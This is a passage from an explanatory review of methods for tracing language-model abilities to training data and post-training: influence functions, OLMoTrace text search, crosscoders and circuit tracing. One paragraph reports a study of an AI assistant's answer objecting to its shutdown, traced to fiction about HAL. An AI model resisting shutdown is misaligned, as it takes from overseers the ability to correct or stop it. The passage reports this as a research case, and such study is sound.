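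H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. In directions where the loss curves steeply, one more example hardly moves the weights, because moving them would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, therefore shrinks the example's effect in steep directions and enlarges it in flat ones.

Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 10 and 1, and the query's gradient is (1, 2). Training example A has the gradient (4, 0) and example B has (0, 1). Taking the dot product of each example's gradient with the query's gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 2. Dividing each term by the corresponding weight's curvature changes the scores to 0.4 and 2, so B has more influence.

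The Hessian has one row and one column for each of the model's weights, so for a model with 52 billion weights it contains about 2.7 × 10²¹ numbers. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, handled a model of this size with an approximation called EK-FAC. It ignores interactions between layers and describes each layer's curvature with two small matrices, one calculated from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces 281 trillion numbers with about 34 million. EK-FAC then corrects the amount of curvature in each direction. The researchers also add a small constant to the curvature to avoid dividing by zero in completely flat directions.

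The formula predicts the result of retraining only if training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, and developers rarely train language models that far. Grosse and colleagues explain that the score instead describes how the finished weights would change if one example were given slightly more emphasis and the weights had to stay close to their current values. They expect the score to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits, and their calculation also left out the weights in the attention heads. Both are serious gaps in explaining abilities that appear abruptly, since some of these abilities appear when several attention heads change together.

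### Reasoning compared with recalling facts

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to compare how two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, answer factual and reasoning questions. Each model answered 40 questions of each kind, and the reasoning questions covered simple arithmetic, the slopes of lines or linear equations. Ranking all the training data for a single question would take about as much computation as pre-training, so the researchers ranked a sample of 5 million documents.

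For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The researchers found some of the steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in less influential documents, so the answers to the reasoning questions were not simply missing from the sample.

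Documents that influenced the models' answers to one slope question tended to influence their answers to the others too, although the questions used different numbers. Many of these documents explained how to calculate a slope, as a formula or in code. Such documents were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. The models therefore seem to have learned a method from many documents instead of memorising answers. If so, an ability can come from the training data even when the data does not contain the problem the model solves.

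The study's main limitations are that its sample may have left out rare but highly influential documents and that the researchers examined only pre-training data. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* applies influence functions to reasoning that models learn in post-training.

Larger models also seem to draw on text that is less obviously related to the question. Grosse and colleagues studied an answer in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave its computer, Hal, behind.

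### How often the scores find the right text

Sindlinger and colleagues could check influence scores against known answers, because their retraining had shown which sentences taught each ability. They looked at the ten highest-scoring sentences for each query and counted how many contained the grammar or fact in question. The best results for each type were:

| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten sentences that contained it |
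|---|---|
| "There are few cars", but not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" | Up to 51% |
| Facts | 35% |
| "The boy hurt himself", but not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |

A simple search for shared words scored 100% for "himself" and "herself". *DATE-LM* (2025) found that methods like influence functions did better on facts than word search after the researchers altered the data so that shared words no longer revealed the source.

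Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. The percentages in the table also depend on comparing each correct sentence with a matching wrong one. The correct sentence alone was not enough for "anymore" and "himself", and someone investigating an unexpected ability may not have a matching pair.

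Dai and colleagues confirmed that sentences with no obvious connection to a point of grammar can help a model learn it. For each point of grammar, they set aside the sentences that contained it, then used influence functions to identify the 60,000 most influential of the rest and removed them. After retraining, accuracy typically fell by 12 percentage points more than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary.

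Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, investigated why data attribution methods do badly on facts. They taught a Qwen model invented facts, so they knew where each one came from. EK-FAC, one such method, found 70% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but only 45% when 50 did. The evidence was usually in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document hid it.

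The usual loss made this worse. Its gradient for a token includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. If the model predicts a token with 99% confidence, this factor cuts the token's gradient to a hundredth, even if the token states the fact. When Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, the methods found 35 to 72 percentage points more of the right documents. But these were invented facts taught by fine-tuning, and they should be much easier to trace than an ability that developed over trillions of tokens.

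### Searching the training text

A much faster approach is to look for exact matches. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute, compares an answer from one of the institute's models with everything that model trained on. For the largest model it supports, this is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest runs of tokens in the answer that also appear in the training data.
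2. Keep the least common ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents containing each run.
4. Merge runs that overlap and extracts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many significant words they share with the whole conversation.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the developers have sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. It works like looking up a word in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the remaining range, so about 42 comparisons narrow 4.6 trillion positions down to one.

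In one example, an Olmo model correctly solved a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose 4 items from 10. The line calculating this as 210 appeared word for word in the model's post-training data. Since the model had trained on that line, it shouldn't count as original. But the model might have learned the calculation from thousands of other lines, so the match doesn't prove that this one caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes. The match also doesn't explain how the model selected the calculation that the problem needed.

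Finding no match also proves little, because this search misses reworded text, just as searches for leaked test questions do. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on those longer than 15 it fell about 30 to 45 points behind another method at ranking the true source. The search also requires the full training data, which most commercial developers keep private.

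### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Researchers can also look for what changed inside a model during post-training. At each layer, a model represents the text as a vector of numbers called activations. Individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers try to describe the vector as a sum of a few features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. A crosscoder is a small network that learns a shared set of features for two models:

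base activations ≈ Σ f_j × d_j,base

chat activations ≈ Σ f_j × d_j,chat

Here f_j is how active feature j is on a piece of text, and each d_j is the feature's direction in one of the models. Both sums also include a constant. A feature appears to be new if its direction has zero length in the base model but not in the chat model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Google's 2-billion-weight Gemma 2. They found that most of the features that appeared new in the original type of crosscoder were not specific to the chat model. Training penalised that crosscoder for the length of its directions, so if a concept was present but weaker in the base model, its direction for that model could shrink to zero. The crosscoder could also represent a concept with one feature in the chat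 model and a different combination of features in the base model.

The researchers detected these errors by measuring how well each supposedly new feature explained the base model's activations. They largely solved the problem by training a crosscoder that keeps only the most active features instead of penalising length. This crosscoder's chat-specific features included several for refusing requests, one for false statements by the user, and one for questions about the model's experiences. The last was over three times as active on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?" About 40% of the chat-specific features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

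Minder and colleagues tested how much of the chat model's behaviour the features explained by using them to adjust the base model's activations, then running the result through the rest of the chat model. This closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions over whole answers, and 78% over the first nine tokens they measured. Over whole answers, however, what the crosscoder failed to capture closed slightly more of the gap than the features did.

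Newer crosscoders are better at finding small changes between models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that standard crosscoders favour features that both models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves room for features that differ, and found a relevant one in all ten of its specially fine-tuned test models, compared with six for the next best method.

A difference between two models may be due to chance. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model several times with different seeds and compared the 10,000 strongest links between features. On a scale from 0 (identical links) to 1 (none in common), each fine-tuned model was about 0.06 from the base model, while the fine-tuned models were 0.034 to 0.038 from each other. Fine-tuning had a real effect, but comparing the base model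 with only one fine-tuned model would have mixed that effect with a good deal of noise.

Chen and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of light reinforcement learning from this noise, even though the model had become better at its task. They also found that a pattern other researchers might have attributed to reinforcement learning was already present in the base model.

Crosscoders can't show whether post-training created a feature or just made an existing one active in new situations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also describes attributing features to fine-tuning as a challenge. Saved checkpoints can narrow down when a change happened. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses models whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage of post-training. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared checkpoints on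 arithmetic that involves carrying digits. In its last comparison, the changes were greatest in a late layer, just before the model wrote the carried digit. According to the paper, this is compatible with later training using an existing mechanism, but is not strong evidence for it.

### Following an answer through the model

Circuit tracing aims to show how features combine to produce a particular answer. In Anthropic's method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, researchers train a network called a transcoder to produce the same outputs as the parts of each layer that process tokens individually, but with features that are easier to interpret. They then replace those parts with the transcoder. Next, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, they fix the attention patterns at the values they had for one prompt, which makes each feature's input an exact sum of contributions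 from earlier features. They draw these contributions as a graph, remove the smallest and work out the circuit by hand.

In Anthropic's introductory example, which Diffchecker reproduces, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answers "Austin" in two steps, first representing Texas and then combining Texas with the request for a capital. To use invented numbers, suppose the input to the feature for saying "Austin" is 8, with 4 from Texas, 3 from the request for a capital and 1 directly from Dallas. The graph would then suggest that the model mostly works out the state first, instead of simply associating Dallas with Austin.

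The researchers can test this by changing the Texas step inside the model. If the model uses that step, replacing Texas with California should change the answer to "Sacramento". The free software package *circuit-tracer* lets other researchers run such experiments by setting features to any value they choose.

The replacement model is an approximation. According to Knowledge Atlas, a site of research notes, the most likely next token in Anthropic's largest one matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. A replacement model can also reach the correct answer through the wrong circuit. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a post on LessWrong, describes a small artificial model whose true circuit was known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step process with a sum of single steps that gave the same answers. In the Dallas example, an error like this would hide the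 Texas step.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also can't explain why the model attended to the right words. Attending to the right words was the crucial change in the abrupt abilities that Baherwani and colleagues studied.

### What a full explanation would need

A full explanation of an ability would have four parts:

- **The data.** Models trained without certain text lack the ability, and this holds across several seeds.
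- **The training stage.** The ability, or the mechanism behind it, is missing before one stage and present after it.
- **The internal mechanism.** The same features or attention heads produce the ability on many different prompts, including ones the researchers did not use to find them.
- **An intervention.** Disabling the mechanism removes the ability without damaging unrelated ones, or adding it to an earlier checkpoint restores the ability.

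Most studies provide only one or two of these. Dai and colleagues identified the training data behind a model's handling of points of grammar but did not look for the mechanism. Baherwani and colleagues found a mechanism and an intervention but did not trace the ability to particular training text.

Blank and colleagues' work on the model that came to prefer cats comes closer to a complete trace. They controlled the data and the training stage, and partly reversed the preference by undoing a change inside the model. But a preference for one animal is a very simple trait, while writing an exploit requires many skills, which may have developed from different data at different stages.

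Identifying the training stage first could make the direct test affordable. Olmo 3's mid-training was much shorter than its pre-training, so repeating it without a suspect dataset would cost only about $40,000, assuming the same cost per token. Influence functions and text search could help choose which datasets to leave out.
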